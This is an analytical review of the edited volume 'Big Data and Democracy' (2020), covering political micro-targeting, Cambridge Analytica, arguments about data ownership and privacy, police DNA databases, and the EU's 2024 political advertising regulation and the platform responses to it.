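# "Big Data and Democracy" (2020), edited by Kevin Macnish and Jai Galliott

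## The book and its editors' argument

*Big Data and Democracy* is a collection of fifteen essays on how the mass collection and analysis of personal data affects elections and the relationship between citizens and the state. Kevin Macnish and Jai Galliott edited it, and Edinburgh University Press published the hardback on 8 July 2020 and the paperback on 30 May 2022. When the hardback came out, Macnish was an assistant professor at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, where he worked on the ethics of surveillance. He had earlier been an analyst and manager at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Galliott, a former officer in the Royal Australian Navy, led a research group on values in defence and security technology at the University of New South Wales. More than half of the 23 contributors are philosophers, and the others work in fields such as political science, computing,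 geography and management.

J. Forrest of the Georgia Institute of Technology reviewed the book for *Choice*, a magazine that advises academic libraries on what to buy. Forrest rated it "Highly recommended" and expected it to age well as a model of how to apply philosophy and social theory to current events. However, the editors based their introduction on very recent news, some of which looked different within months. A journal review, *Big data and democracy*, appeared in April 2022.

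### The four parts

Part One concerns the data that states and companies hold on citizens. Its chapters cover government "nudges", Carl Fox's idea of opacity respect (the state should decline to measure how capable its citizens are), the claim that people own their data, and police databases. Part Two is about campaigns. Joe Saunders writes on dark advertising, which is visible only to its chosen recipients, and two chapters report original data, one from German Twitter during the 2017 election and one from the social media feeds of fifteen Danish politicians. Part Three is about the technology and how far anyone can check or trust its output. Part Four covers anonymity, public inquiries and ethical guidelines.

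Four chapters in the second half are only loosely related to the theme. John MacWillie traces data storage from the room-sized computers of the 1950s to today's layered systems, and argues that the public cannot inspect the algorithms inside them. His best example is the New York City Police Department, which stopped using the analytics firm Palantir in 2017 and asked for its past analyses in a form that another system could read. Palantir refused, saying this would reveal trade secrets.

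Tim McFarland, Galliott and Massimiliano Cappuccio take three paradoxes that Neil Richards and Jonathan King set out in 2013 and apply them to armed forces. The first is that data collectors use opaque methods to make the world transparent. The second is that by identifying people, collectors can change who those people are. The third is that the data that gives collectors power also exposes them to breaches and scandal.

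Philip Garnett and Sarah Hughes use the same tools to examine the state. The US Army released the records of the 2013 court martial of Chelsea Manning, the soldier who leaked military files to WikiLeaks, as about 2,200 PDF files that readers could not usefully search. Garnett and Hughes ran text recognition on the files and linked documents that mention the same people or places.

Harald Stelzer and Hristina Veljanova close the book with a checklist that derives seven criteria from six values, such as privacy and autonomy. Each criterion has indicators that an auditor could check, such as whether users can withdraw consent. When two basic values conflict, Stelzer and Veljanova rely on moral intuition and case-by-case weighing, and they concede that no sure method exists for this.

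### Big data and the cases behind the book

Macnish and Galliott use "big data" to mean both the exponentially growing mass of digital information that phones, cloud storage, social networks and connected devices produce, and the advanced analytics that process it. The usual industry definition, which MacWillie's chapter and Stelzer and Veljanova's chapter both start from, covers only volume, velocity and variety, meaning how much data there is, how fast it moves and how mixed its forms are. Because the editors include analysis in the term, they can claim that big data changes how people come to know things, not just how much they know. Their definition also makes objections to "big data" ambiguous, since an objection may be to collecting the data, drawing inferences from it or eventually using it, and these call for different remedies.

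According to the editors, the term "big data" reached the general public in early 2012, when Charles Duhigg reported in the *New York Times* that the American retailer Target had identified a teenage girl as pregnant before she had told her father. Early discussion was mostly about shopping and privacy. It expanded to medicine when the British government announced Care.data in 2014, a plan to put every patient's data into a single database without seeking consent, and when the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, passed sensitive patient information to Google DeepMind. Edward Snowden's leaks from the US National Security Agency added claims that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting internet data in bulk to look for patterns that might indicate threats.

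The discussion of big data turned to elections late, although campaigns were already using it. Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign asked supporters to install a Facebook app, which gave the campaign data on them and their friends. The press largely admired this, but by 2018 it was covering the use of Facebook data by the firm Cambridge Analytica as a scandal. The editors point out that in the meantime many more people had started getting their news through social media, and fake news had grown along with this. They also cite the 2016 Brexit referendum, after which the official Leave campaign said big data had played a pivotal role, and the 2017 German election. For Germany, they report anxiety about fake accounts, bots, foreign propaganda and targeted advertising, but no measured effect.

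### From the poster to the private message

Among political practices, the editors worry most about micro-targeting, the use of personal data to send different political messages to small groups or individuals. They begin with the case in its favour. If a party knows that a voter cares about welfare spending and not at all about defence, it can tell her only about its welfare policy. It can also tell a soldier that her job is safe. Each learns more about what matters to her than she would from a general leaflet. The drawback is that neither sees what the party told the other.

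Macnish and Galliott consider the objection that tailoring political messages is not new. Candidates have adapted their words to their audiences since ancient Athens, canvassers do it on doorsteps, and parties have long put up different posters in different parts of the same city. The editors answer that a poster for one district still hangs in a public street, where an opponent or a voter from elsewhere can read it and object, whereas other citizens have no opportunity to examine a message sent to an individual on social media.

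The editors then argue that if parties make their claims in private, citizens cannot discuss them together. Without this discussion, the shared identity and political culture that a stable democracy needs begin to weaken, and the electorate may break into separate communities. Citizens then lose some control over political institutions, and trust and civic commitment decline. They add that echo chambers and filter bubbles, in which people mostly encounter views like their own, make all of this worse.

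The first step is close to a matter of logic, since nobody can contest a claim they have never seen. The later steps are empirical, and the editors word them as risks and offer no evidence for them in the introduction. These steps might not follow, for example because targeted messages come on top of a public campaign of debates, manifestos and news coverage, so a voter who receives a private advertisement has usually heard a good deal in public as well. The editors do not address how much private messaging it would take to weaken a common political culture.

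Door-to-door canvassing is a harder case for the editors than the campaign poster. A canvasser's promise is also private, so by the editors' reasoning it should count as a threat to public discussion, but hardly anyone believes it is one. The difference is scale, since a canvasser reaches only a few dozen houses in an evening. Dave Kinkead and David Douglas make this point in their chapter, where they argue that tailored messages used to have little effect and that messages with a large effect used to be open to scrutiny. The editors' argument therefore has to consider a message's reach as well as its privacy, and it concerns how messages are delivered at least as much as the data. Data gives a party a reason to send different messages, but the platform hides them. If platforms published every version of every political advertisement and left the targeting unchanged, the editors' main objection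 would be much weaker.

The editors open by listing immigration, protectionism and nationalism as challenges of the past decade, then claim that managing big data will be the greatest challenge for democracies in the coming one. They never argue for this ranking. The claim is far larger than their argument about posters, which doesn't depend on it. They also look beyond elections, to the parole boards and police forces that are testing predictive software, and to people on welfare, who must share their data with the state to receive support.

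### Two figures in the introduction

The editors write that the Obama app may have gathered data on as many as 190 million people. The figure comes from multiplying a million users by an average of 190 friends each. This assumes that no two users had a friend in common, but supporters of the same candidate often know one another. The true number is 190 million divided by the average number of app users each friend was connected to. If that average was five, the total falls to 38 million. "As many as" makes the figure an upper limit, but a limit that high is not very informative in a country with roughly 240 million adults.

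For their second figure, the editors state that data doubles every year and that in ten years' time, with 150 billion networked sensors in use, it will double every 12 hours. They cite no source, but the passage follows almost word for word *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?*, a Scientific American article that Helbing, Frey and colleagues (2017) had first published in German in 2015. Dirk Helbing had also made the forecast in an August 2015 blog post, *SMART DATA* (2015), again with a horizon of ten years, so the original date was 2025. The 2017 article and the book both kept the words "10 years", which moved the date to 2027 and then to 2030.

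No such growth occurred in 2025, and it could not have lasted. A doubling every 12 hours means 730 doublings in a year, or growth by a factor of about 10²²⁰. MacWillie gives the world's storage capacity in 2014 as 4.6 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes). Starting from that amount, the data would exceed 10⁸⁰ bits, about one for every atom in the observable universe, in a little over three months.

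Even the yearly doubling of data production is much faster than the growth in storage that MacWillie reports in his chapter. He finds that storage capacity grew by 31 per cent a year between 1986 and 2014, doubling roughly every two and a half years. Both rates could be right, since machines discard much of what they record, but the slower one is the better guide to how fast lasting records accumulate. The editors' case against private messages does not depend on any of these rates, but their call for immediate investigation relies heavily on them.

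### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was the brand under which SCL, a British group of companies, did most of its business. In September 2016 its chief executive, Alexander Nix, spoke at the Concordia Summit in New York about the firm's work on Ted Cruz's failed campaign for the Republican presidential nomination. Nix said the firm had survey answers from "hundreds and hundreds of thousands" of Americans and had used them to build a model that could estimate the personality of every adult in the country. A campaign could then tailor each message to the recipient's personality. Macnish and Galliott quote the talk at some length. They note that the firm later closed under scrutiny of how it had acquired its data, but they still treat the techniques Nix described as showing what social media and big data analytics can do together.

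The most directly relevant official account is a letter to Parliament dated 2 October 2020, three months after the book came out. Elizabeth Denham, head of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote it to conclude an investigation that had run since 2017. The ICO (2020) traced the Facebook data to Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, and his personality quiz app. About 300,000 people used the app. Facebook then let apps read data about a user's friends unless those friends had restricted it, so the app collected data on up to 87 million people, by Facebook's estimate. Kogan combined quiz results with records of what people had "liked" to model the personalities of users and of friends who had never taken the quiz.

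Facebook tightened its rules in April 2014 and in May rejected Kogan's request for longer access, but it let the app keep running through a grace period. In June his company signed a contract to sell the results to SCL. The Obama app had relied on the same access two years before. Its users at least knew they were dealing with a campaign, but neither their friends nor the friends of Kogan's users had agreed to anything.

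SCL eventually received data on about 30 million American voters. Its staff matched these people by name, date of birth and location to voter files and consumer records the firm already held. They then used machine learning to score them for partisanship and other traits, so that clients could aim advertisements at clusters of similar people. Investigators reconstructed this from seized equipment holding 700 terabytes of data, and the ICO found little special in it. Most of the analysis ran on free, widely used software libraries. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the firm's own staff doubted the results and worried about its leaders' public claims.

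The firm advertised "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans", which the ICO thought may have been an exaggeration. The most detailed data set it could identify from September 2015 held about 3,000 data points on each of 100 million people. The personality inventories, which were central to Nix's pitch, held ten data points on each of 30 million people, or about one adult in eight.

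The ICO concluded that Kogan's data could not have played a part in the Brexit referendum, because the data he gave SCL was about American voters. The firm had made some early enquiries and done a limited analysis of UK Independence Party membership data for Leave.EU, an unofficial Leave campaign. This is closer to the editors' cautious statement that Cambridge Analytica gave Leave.EU initial help than to the story many people remember. Vote Leave, the official campaign, advertised through AggregateIQ, a Canadian company with close ties to SCL. AggregateIQ used Facebook's standard tools to find users similar to those in the personal data Vote Leave supplied.

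None of this cleared everyone. Facebook paid a penalty of £500,000, Vote Leave £40,000 and Leave.EU £15,000, and Nix is disqualified from acting as a company director for seven years. The evidence also had gaps, because some of the seized devices were damaged or encrypted and several senior figures declined interviews. *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions* (Lucas, 2020) attacked how Brexit's defenders used the letter. Lucas, a former MP, also read the letter as confirmation that unlawfully obtained Facebook data had supported Donald Trump's election. He went further than Denham, who wrote that her office suspected such use in the 2016 presidential campaign, and that the digital evidence did not show whether Kogan's data had gone into any specific part of a campaign.

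The regulator's findings weaken part of the editors' argument. Their objection to private messages concerns who can see a message, and it would stand even if Cambridge Analytica's advertisements had persuaded nobody. But Nix's talk was the main evidence for their statement that the effectiveness of these techniques appears to have reached new heights, and the regulator found that the methods behind the talk were ordinary and the claims inflated. Denham's office did not try to measure whether any of the advertisements had changed a vote.

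## Arguments about using data to influence voters and citizens

Four chapters of the book object to data-driven influence on grounds that don't depend on whether targeted advertisements change votes. Two concern campaigns and two concern the state. In *Dark Advertising and the Democratic Process*, Joe Saunders, a philosopher at Durham University, objects that dark advertisements, which only their recipients see, bypass public discussion and let a party promise different things to different groups.

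### Advertising out of public view

Saunders's main example is Vote Leave. Dominic Cummings, the campaign's director, wrote afterwards that he had resisted advice to spend heavily on posters and had put about 98 per cent of the advertising money into digital. According to Cummings, no journalist reported how the campaign was spending this money, while a few posters got plenty of coverage. Saunders concludes from this and similar evidence that dark advertisements stay out of the national conversation, that political reporters struggle to track them, and that outsiders cannot challenge or fact-check them. He takes two longer-term worries from a London School of Economics policy brief: that campaigns may stop talking to people who seem unlikely to vote, and that candidates may lean on divisive issues, such as immigration, that they would handle more carefully with a general audience.

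Saunders argues that the healthier the discussion of policies and campaigns, the healthier the democracy, and that dark advertisements make the discussion less healthy. He considered saying that more discussion makes for a healthier democracy, but rejected this because a dark advertisement can start a lively discussion among people who already agree and who confirm each other's prejudices. By healthy discussion he means the reverse of the faults he has just listed, so the claim that dark advertisements make discussion less healthy is true almost by definition. The remaining question is how much public discussion matters.

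To test this, Saunders imagines "Democracy 2.0", in which parties have equal funding and thoughtful policies and deceive no one. All campaigning is private and online, and citizens never discuss policies in public. Each citizen hears from every party, then votes in line with their own interests and values. Colleagues objected that such citizens would be passive and would not learn to see each other's point of view. Saunders therefore lets citizens correspond privately with the parties, supervised by regulators, and adds other people's perspectives to the information they receive. Another objection was that citizens ought to engage with one another and not just with parties. He grants that Democracy 2.0 may therefore fall short of the ideal, but he thinks it is still a democracy. He concludes that public discussion is extremely important but not strictly necessary. It is important in the actual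 world because parties have unequal money and some of them mislead people, and open discussion is a safeguard against both.

The regulators matter more to this example than Saunders acknowledges. He removes public discussion from his imaginary democracy but keeps outside scrutiny, because the regulators monitor the private correspondence. The example suggests that a democracy could manage without public debate if somebody reliable checked what the parties were saying. If public discussion is valuable mainly as a safeguard, a regulator or a published archive of advertisements could partly replace it. But neither would get citizens to reason with each other, and I suspect many readers will think this is the more important loss.

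### Contradictory promises and the two mandates

In discussing the charge about contradictory promises, Saunders draws on work about dog whistles, which are political messages that have a plain meaning for most hearers and a second meaning for a chosen group. The philosopher Jennifer Saul gives the example of "inner city", which has come to stand for "black" in American politics. A politician who would face a rebuke for demanding harsher measures against black criminals can safely demand a crackdown on inner-city crime.

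The political theorists Robert Goodin and Michael Saward point out that dog whistles revived an older practice. Candidates who toured by train could tell each town something different, because the newspapers were local and nobody noticed the discrepancies. Saunders treats dark advertising as the next stage in this history, not a radically new threat. Campaigns now work on a different scale and can find out more about the people they address. Saunders does not discuss another difference between dog whistles and dark advertising. A dog whistle is public, like the editors' campaign poster, so an opponent can decode it.

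Goodin and Saward distinguish a mandate to rule, which is the right to hold office after winning an election, from a policy mandate, which is the right to carry out particular policies because voters endorsed them. Suppose 100 people vote in a two-party contest, and one party privately tells some of them that it will cut immigration and others that it will raise it. Each promise gets the party 27 votes, and it wins by 54 to 46. The party has a mandate to rule, but it has no policy mandate to cut or raise immigration, because only 27 of the 100 voters endorsed each policy and just as many of its own supporters endorsed the opposite.

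Saul argues that Goodin and Saward do not go far enough, because if people voted on that single issue, the mandate to rule is also undermined in any meaningful sense. In the same example, if the party had announced one policy openly and all 27 supporters of the other policy had stayed at home, it would have lost by 27 to 46. It would also have lost if only nine of them had stayed at home (45 to 46), or if only five had switched to the rival party (49 to 51).

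The party could reply that 54 people did vote for it, and that every winner gets some votes through misunderstanding. This is a fair defence of its legal right to office. Saul's argument also depends on how people would have voted if they had seen both messages, which would be very hard to establish in a real election with dozens of issues. The argument about policy mandates is stronger because the contradictory messages are themselves the evidence.

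Macnish and Galliott overstate Saunders's conclusion when they summarise his chapter. They write that parties which win by such means have "no democratic mandate to govern", but Saunders claims only that mixed messages can undermine mandates, and he notes that neither Saul nor Goodin and Saward think they always do. Mixed messages undermine a mandate only if the promises are incompatible, and the party in the editors' example may be able to keep its separate promises on welfare and defence jobs. A party could also send the same dark advertisement to the whole electorate, which would bypass public discussion without involving conflicting promises.

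### Reach, targeting and collective judgement

Dave Kinkead and David Douglas argue in *The Network and the Demos* that private messages also threaten an electorate's ability to get things right. They focus on epistemic justifications of democracy, which hold that many people deciding together tend to reach better answers than any one of them would alone. One of their examples is Francis Galton's study of 787 bets on the weight of an ox at a country fair, in which the median guess was within 0.8 per cent of the true weight.

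Kinkead and Douglas also rely on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and voters judge independently and are each slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. This happens because the correct answer's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the chance variation grows only with its square root. If each voter is right 51 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 58 per cent of the time. For 10,001 voters, Kinkead and Douglas give 99.99 per cent, which would actually take roughly 35,000 voters. The correct figure is about 98 per cent, but the error does not affect their argument.

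The theorem also implies that the majority of a large group will probably be wrong if each member is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If a campaign's manipulation reduced each voter's chance of being right from 51 to 49 per cent, the chance that a majority of 10,001 was right would fall from about 98 per cent to about 2 per cent. Mistakes that a campaign encourages in many people at once do not cancel out in a large group as random mistakes do. However, the theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, and elections are partly about whose interests should come first.

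The epistemic case for democracy rests partly on voting and partly on the "marketplace of ideas", the view, usually traced to John Stuart Mill, that people exchange their errors for truth when they can hear and answer competing claims. Kinkead and Douglas argue that the limits of communication technology used to protect this process. A speaker in the Athenian marketplace could whisper to one person and play on that person's weaknesses (narrowcasting), or shout to everyone (broadcasting). If he shouted, he had to appeal to many kinds of people at once, and any of them could shout back. Newspapers and television let politicians reach more people but made it harder to tailor a message, since a claim that pleased one group also reached people it angered. Politicians who made conflicting promises risked their reputations.

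Social media and data analytics removed this trade-off. A campaign can now reach millions of people while showing each version of a message only to those likely to welcome it. The people best placed to spot a falsehood may never see it, because it goes to people with less reason to object. Campaigns can also show different versions to random groups and count the clicks, so they learn what works far more precisely than an orator could by watching a crowd. Kinkead and Douglas add that platforms choose content by how much attention it attracts, regardless of accuracy. They are less worried about open posts, such as those on Twitter, because outsiders can read them.

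This explains well why tailoring matters more at a large scale, but it makes broadcasting look safer than it was. Twentieth-century dictators used radio to spread lies to whole populations without any tailoring. Kinkead and Douglas themselves note that mass media are vulnerable to central control. A public message gets scrutiny only where opponents are free to answer it. Their evidence on personality modelling is also weak, since they cite the same talk by Alexander Nix that the editors quote.

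### Measuring how well citizens choose

Carl Fox, a lecturer at the University of Leeds, is concerned with what politicians learn about citizens, even if the politicians never send them a message. In *Politics, Big Data and Opacity Respect*, he starts by asking why anyone should treat people as equals when they differ in every ability, including the abilities that make someone an agent, such as reflecting on desires and making plans.

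Fox takes his answer from a 2011 article by the philosopher Ian Carter, who built on John Rawls's idea of a "range property". Something has a range property if its degree of some other, measurable property falls within a given range. For example, someone who is 181 cm tall and someone who is 195 cm tall both have the property of being over 180 cm tall, and neither has more of it than the other. In the same way, everyone whose capacities pass a certain minimum is equally a moral agent.

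Carter argues that people should ignore differences in how capable others are as agents, once they pass the minimum, because everyone has an interest in "outward dignity", which depends on being able to keep some things from other people's view. Nobody looks consistent or sensible under close scrutiny, and an observer who studies a person's failings for long enough may stop seeing an agent and see only a collection of faults. Respecting people as equals therefore means not measuring their capacities above the minimum, which Carter calls opacity respect. He and Fox allow exceptions, such as for doctors who must assess a patient's capacity.

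Fox thinks the state owes its citizens this kind of respect because it works for them and has great power over them. It should presume that they are authorities on their own lives. He describes a study of film choices in which people put documentaries on their lists but watched action films and romantic comedies first. With enough data, an analyst might judge a person's interests better than that person can, and a government with this knowledge would be tempted to interfere. Fox concludes that elected officials, civil servants and candidates should neither commission nor use algorithms to find out how well citizens exercise the capacities that make them agents, even if the ultimate aim is to win votes or improve welfare.

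The rule covers less of modern campaigning than it might seem to. A party that works out that a voter cares about hospitals has learned nothing about how well she makes decisions, only what she prefers. Scoring how easily fear sways her would be a much clearer violation. Personality profiles are somewhere in between, and Fox admits that his conclusion remains vague.

Fox considers the objection that his position is naive because a sensible government should take account of the mental shortcuts that, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed, lead people into error. A health department that wants people to eat more salad, for example, needs to know how they behave at a buffet. Fox replies that researchers can study such behaviour without the government's involvement. Other academics then criticise the findings, the public debates them, and a party may eventually put a policy based on them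 to the voters.

This reply works for findings about people in general, although Fox probably did not need it there. A finding that most people take the food nearest to them does not rank any citizen below another. The reply fails for policies that require the state to assess individuals. Suppose a majority votes for a pension scheme that sets each person's contribution by a score for self-control. The state would then be doing what Fox opposes, and the majority's approval would not mean that everyone the state scored had consented. Fox also relies on voters to endorse particular policies at the ballot box, so his argument needs policy mandates, which contradictory private promises undermine.

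In *Big Data, Consequentialism and Privacy*, Kieron O'Hara of the University of Southampton discusses governments' use of data to nudge people. Nudges change how choices are presented without forbidding any option. O'Hara does not object to most of them, such as white lines on a road or trials of different official letters. He is more worried about nudges that use personal data to guide people towards the choice they would have made with full information. Somebody else has to work out what that choice is, so the person no longer sets the goal. O'Hara therefore rejects the claim that nudging extends citizens' freedom.

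O'Hara also points out that a prediction can change the behaviour it predicts. A government collects data, makes a prediction from it, and later applies that prediction, assuming that people will still be acting as they did when the data was collected. But by then officials or citizens may know about the prediction and act differently because of it. The government could correct for this by collecting new data and predicting again, but that would mean watching people more closely, which Fox wants it to avoid.

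### Hidden advertising under EU law

Saunders noted that Facebook had promised to make political advertisements more transparent. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) dates the company's transparency tools to 2018. Political advertisers had to prove who they were, and Meta stored their advertisements in a public Ad Library with information about targeting and spending. Facebook's political advertisements were therefore already more transparent when the book came out than Saunders's description implies, though that transparency depended on the company's own rules.

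The EU then made transparency a legal duty through *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, political advertisements, online and offline, must carry a clear label and state who paid for them, how much they cost and which audience the advertiser targeted. The regulation also restricts targeting. According to the news site Pulse-Z, campaigns may use personal data only if it comes directly from the person concerned, who must have given explicit and separate consent for political advertising. The regulation almost completely bans the use of sensitive data, including inferred political views.

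Meta and Google responded by leaving the EU market for political advertising. Meta stopped delivering political, electoral and social issue advertisements there on 6 October 2025, calling the requirements unworkable and objecting in particular to the limits on targeting. Google objected in *An update on political advertising in the European Union* that the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably, and that the company lacked dependable data on local elections across 27 countries. Politicians can still post on Meta's platforms without paying.

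Critics disagree about who is to blame for Meta and Google's ban on political advertising. Ingo Dachwitz (2026), in *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* ("With their ban, Meta and Google help the AfD"), argues that the companies made a calculated decision to ban it instead of obeying the EU's rules. In *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026), Who Targets Me, which monitors online political advertising, puts more of the blame on the law. It thinks the platforms would probably have kept running political ads if the EU had required only transparency and checks on advertisers.

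The same group reports that German parties and other political actors spent around €14 million on advertisements in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75 per cent of political spending on the major platforms. The Greens spent about ten times as much, and the centre-right CDU and centre-left SPD each spent about five times as much. Who Targets Me infers that the withdrawal hurt mainstream parties most and probably helped shape the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt. The figures are good evidence of which parties had been using the advertising they lost, but not that any party lost votes as a result.

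The platforms have not fully enforced their bans. A few hundred advertisements mentioning German parties got through Meta's checks before the Saxony-Anhalt election, although they reached few people. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes systemic failures during Hungary's election in April 2026. In September, *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) in The Irish Times reported that Irish politicians' advertisements were still appearing, and that Meta rejected them when it learned of them.

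The Commission launched a pilot version of the EU's own public archive of political ads on 12 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026), publishers can use it voluntarily, and their legal duties will begin only when the Commission officially deploys it, on a date it has yet to announce. Entries will include the sponsor, the amount spent, the source of the money and whether the advertiser used personal data for targeting.

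A complete archive would address most of Saunders's objection about public discussion, since reporters could track advertisements and opponents could challenge them. It would not address his objection about contradictory promises, because a party could still make them. The archive would protect the party's policy mandate only if voters found out before polling day and the party had to choose between the promises. In the example above, if the 54 supporters learned of both promises the day after the election, the party would hold office without a policy mandate for either. An archive of paid advertisements also doesn't cover ordinary posts and political influencers, which Who Targets Me lists among what remains now that Meta and Google have left the market.

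## Arguments about holding personal data and deciding by algorithm

A public archive of political advertisements would show what campaigns tell different voters, but it would not settle who should control the personal data used to target them. In *A Pre-Occupation with Possession* (2020), Macnish and Stephanie Gauttier, his colleague at Twente, argue against the popular view that people own the data about them, and say that ownership would not give people the control they want.

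### Who owns personal data?

Macnish and Gauttier take ownership to mean that only the owner decides what happens to a thing. They can see why people want this control over their data. Owners could keep their data from anyone who might use it against them, and people usually know best what would hurt them. One gay man might find it unbearable if strangers knew about his sexuality, while another would be proud to tell them. Firms such as CitizenMe already help people sell their data, which presupposes that they own it.

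Macnish and Gauttier accept that people can own data about themselves but deny that they own it by default. One argument for default ownership starts from self-ownership. G. A. Cohen argued that nobody should force a person with two good eyes to give one to a blind person, and Luciano Floridi has compared "my information" to "my body". Macnish and Gauttier reply that an eye donor loses the eye, but someone who shares data still has it. If people could give others sight without any real loss to themselves, they would have little excuse for refusing. Macnish and Gauttier add that taking part of someone's body would be theft, but that nobody would use this word for how Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook data. This second reply is weaker, because most of the people in that data had never agreed to anything, and a believer in data ownership would call that theft.

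If people don't own the data from the start, they can own it only by acquiring it. John Locke thought that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. A user puts some work into a post, but a company that turns posts into a personality profile arguably puts in more, so under Locke's theory the company has the stronger claim. Robert Nozick held that ownership requires a just first acquisition followed by just transfers, but he never explained what makes a first acquisition just.

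For Hegel, a thing belongs to whoever occupies it first, because owning things develops a person's character. Unclaimed data would then belong to whoever took it first. Adam Henschke defends a version of Hegel's theory in which people have a claim to whatever they need to develop as individuals. Macnish and Gauttier object that people hardly need a record of yesterday's chocolate bar to develop as individuals, and that needing something, such as a computer, doesn't make a person its owner. David Hume based property on convention, and no settled conventions exist for personal data. Hume also allowed that property first taken by force can become legitimate once people accept it, so his theory would reward companies that take data now and wait for people to accept it.

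Macnish and Gauttier argue that even if the law made people the owners of their data for the good this would do, many would lose control of it by selling. Companies would offer tempting prices, and after a sale the buyer would have the right to use the data and the seller would have no right to interfere. A regulator could restrict the trade, but the regulator and the company would then have control.

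This argument is convincing about outright sales, but less so about licences. A novelist who licenses a book to a publisher still owns it and can limit what the publisher does with it. A law could also make some rights over data impossible to sell, as many countries do with an author's right to be named.

Solove, in *Privacy as Property?*, agrees with Macnish and Gauttier that property rights fail to protect privacy, as he first argued in 2004. Jurcys, Donewald and colleagues, in *Ownership of User-Held Data*, argue instead that individuals should own the data they gather from different sources and keep in a personal cloud. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because owning the copy in a personal cloud would not by itself give anyone a say over Facebook's copy.

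### Shared custody

Macnish and Gauttier would replace the owner's rights with duties for everyone who holds the data. They call anyone with access to personal data a "custodian", who must try to prevent its use from causing reasonably foreseeable harm. A custodian who passes the data on is still responsible for harm that was foreseeable at the time, and the recipient shares that responsibility. The person the data describes is usually a custodian too.

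In one of their examples, employees give their employer physiological data so that it can measure stress and improve working conditions. If the employer leaks the data to a line manager, the employer is responsible for any resulting harm. If an employee leaks it, that employee and whoever receives the data are responsible. Colleagues who gave no data may also suffer if the firm reorganises work around the results. An ownership theory leaves out these colleagues because none of the data is theirs, but custodians have to consider them. This requirement is the proposal's main strength, because organisations often use data about some people to make decisions about others.

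Macnish and Gauttier also apply the idea of custody to the Cambridge Analytica case. They argue that the firm had a duty not to use the data harmfully, and that Facebook should have asked what the data was for and checked the resulting advertisements. If Facebook had made proper checks and Cambridge Analytica had lied anyway, Facebook would not have been to blame for handing over the data. Users were partly responsible too, because they uploaded data knowing that Facebook made its money from such data.

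However, Macnish and Gauttier grant that users could not have foreseen a use of their data that developed only later. They also grant that each user could deal only with their own data, while the problem came from everyone's data combined. The standard of foreseeable harm should therefore give users no responsibility for what Cambridge Analytica did. Knowing that a company profits from data is very different from foreseeing that a campaign will build personality profiles from it. Someone who used the quiz app arguably counts as a custodian who passed on his friends' data, but he could not have foreseen that use either.

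Custody also gives people less control over their data than ownership would. An owner could refuse to let a company analyse her messages, for example, even if nobody could foresee any harm from it. Macnish and Gauttier want custodians to share control, but they don't say who prevails when custodians disagree.

Harm is especially hard to foresee when it comes from combining records. In *Beyond the Concept of Anonymity* (2020), Björn Lundgren of the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm imagines Jane, who publishes a list of her favourite films. Nothing else can be linked to the list yet, but if a streaming service that she later joins releases "anonymised" viewing records, the list could show which are hers. Lundgren argues that the list harms her from the start, because it limits what she can keep anonymous in future. In another example, someone has compiled sensitive facts about an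 unnamed person, and Joe knows that if he communicates freely he will reveal that the person is him. He has to censor himself or accept exposure, so he suffers harm even if nobody identifies him. Lundgren concludes that the ability to be anonymous is what matters, and he understands it as reasonable control over what one communicates. Complete control would be impossible, because listeners always infer more than a speaker says.

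### DNA databases and crime prediction

Tom Sorell of the University of Warwick is much less worried about stored data. In *Policing with Big Data*, he defends police databases of DNA profiles and sees nothing wrong in principle with one that covers everyone.

Sorell argues that privacy protects three zones: the body, the home and the mind. The mind matters most, in his view, because people need room to work out what they believe without having to declare it. He rejects the idea that privacy is control over information about oneself. When a newspaper reports that a politician took a bribe, the politician loses control of that information, but the report doesn't invade his privacy. Photographs of the inside of his home would invade it.

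A DNA sample can give a scientist insight into one of these zones, the body, because its cells carry information about illnesses and physical traits. Police databases hold profiles, which record a person's sex and a set of repeated DNA sequences that don't code for genes. A profile is almost unique to one person but reveals very little else about them. Sorell compares this to knowing only that a woman has won two Nobel prizes, which in Marie Curie's time identified her but revealed nothing private about her. British authorities destroy most samples soon after making the profile.

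Sorell also argues that DNA cannot be wholly private to one person, because relatives share it. This can also count against his position, because one person's arrest exposes relatives who were never under suspicion. For example, a partial match may lead police to the brother of someone in the database.

The UK database held profiles of over 5 million people when Sorell wrote, about 8 per cent of the population. Until 2008, police could take DNA from almost anyone they arrested and keep it permanently. The ruling in *S and Marper v. United Kingdom* ended this. Sorell attributes the ruling to the European Court of Justice, an EU institution, but it came from the European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the Council of Europe. S was a child whom a court had acquitted, and prosecutors had dropped the case against Marper. Under later rules, police can keep a convicted adult's profile indefinitely.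 If someone is charged with a serious offence but not convicted, police can keep the profile for three years, or five with special permission. If someone is not convicted of a minor offence, police generally cannot keep the profile.

Critics say that such a large DNA database treats much of the population as suspects. Sorell replies that airport staff check every passenger without suspecting them all. He thinks a database implies even less suspicion, because most profiles would never be examined and a person would attract attention only if their profile matched DNA from a crime scene. A failed match can also clear someone whom a detective wrongly suspects. A universal database would also be fairer than one built from arrests, since it would not over-represent groups that the police arrest more often.

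Sorell sets conditions for a universal database. Police should use it only for the most serious crimes and for very common ones such as burglary, and few officials should have access. The country also needs fair trials, reasonable criminal laws and proportionate sentences, and the matching must produce few false positives. He concedes that if a government introduced a universal database now, people would probably feel they were all being treated like criminals, and that this counts against starting one.

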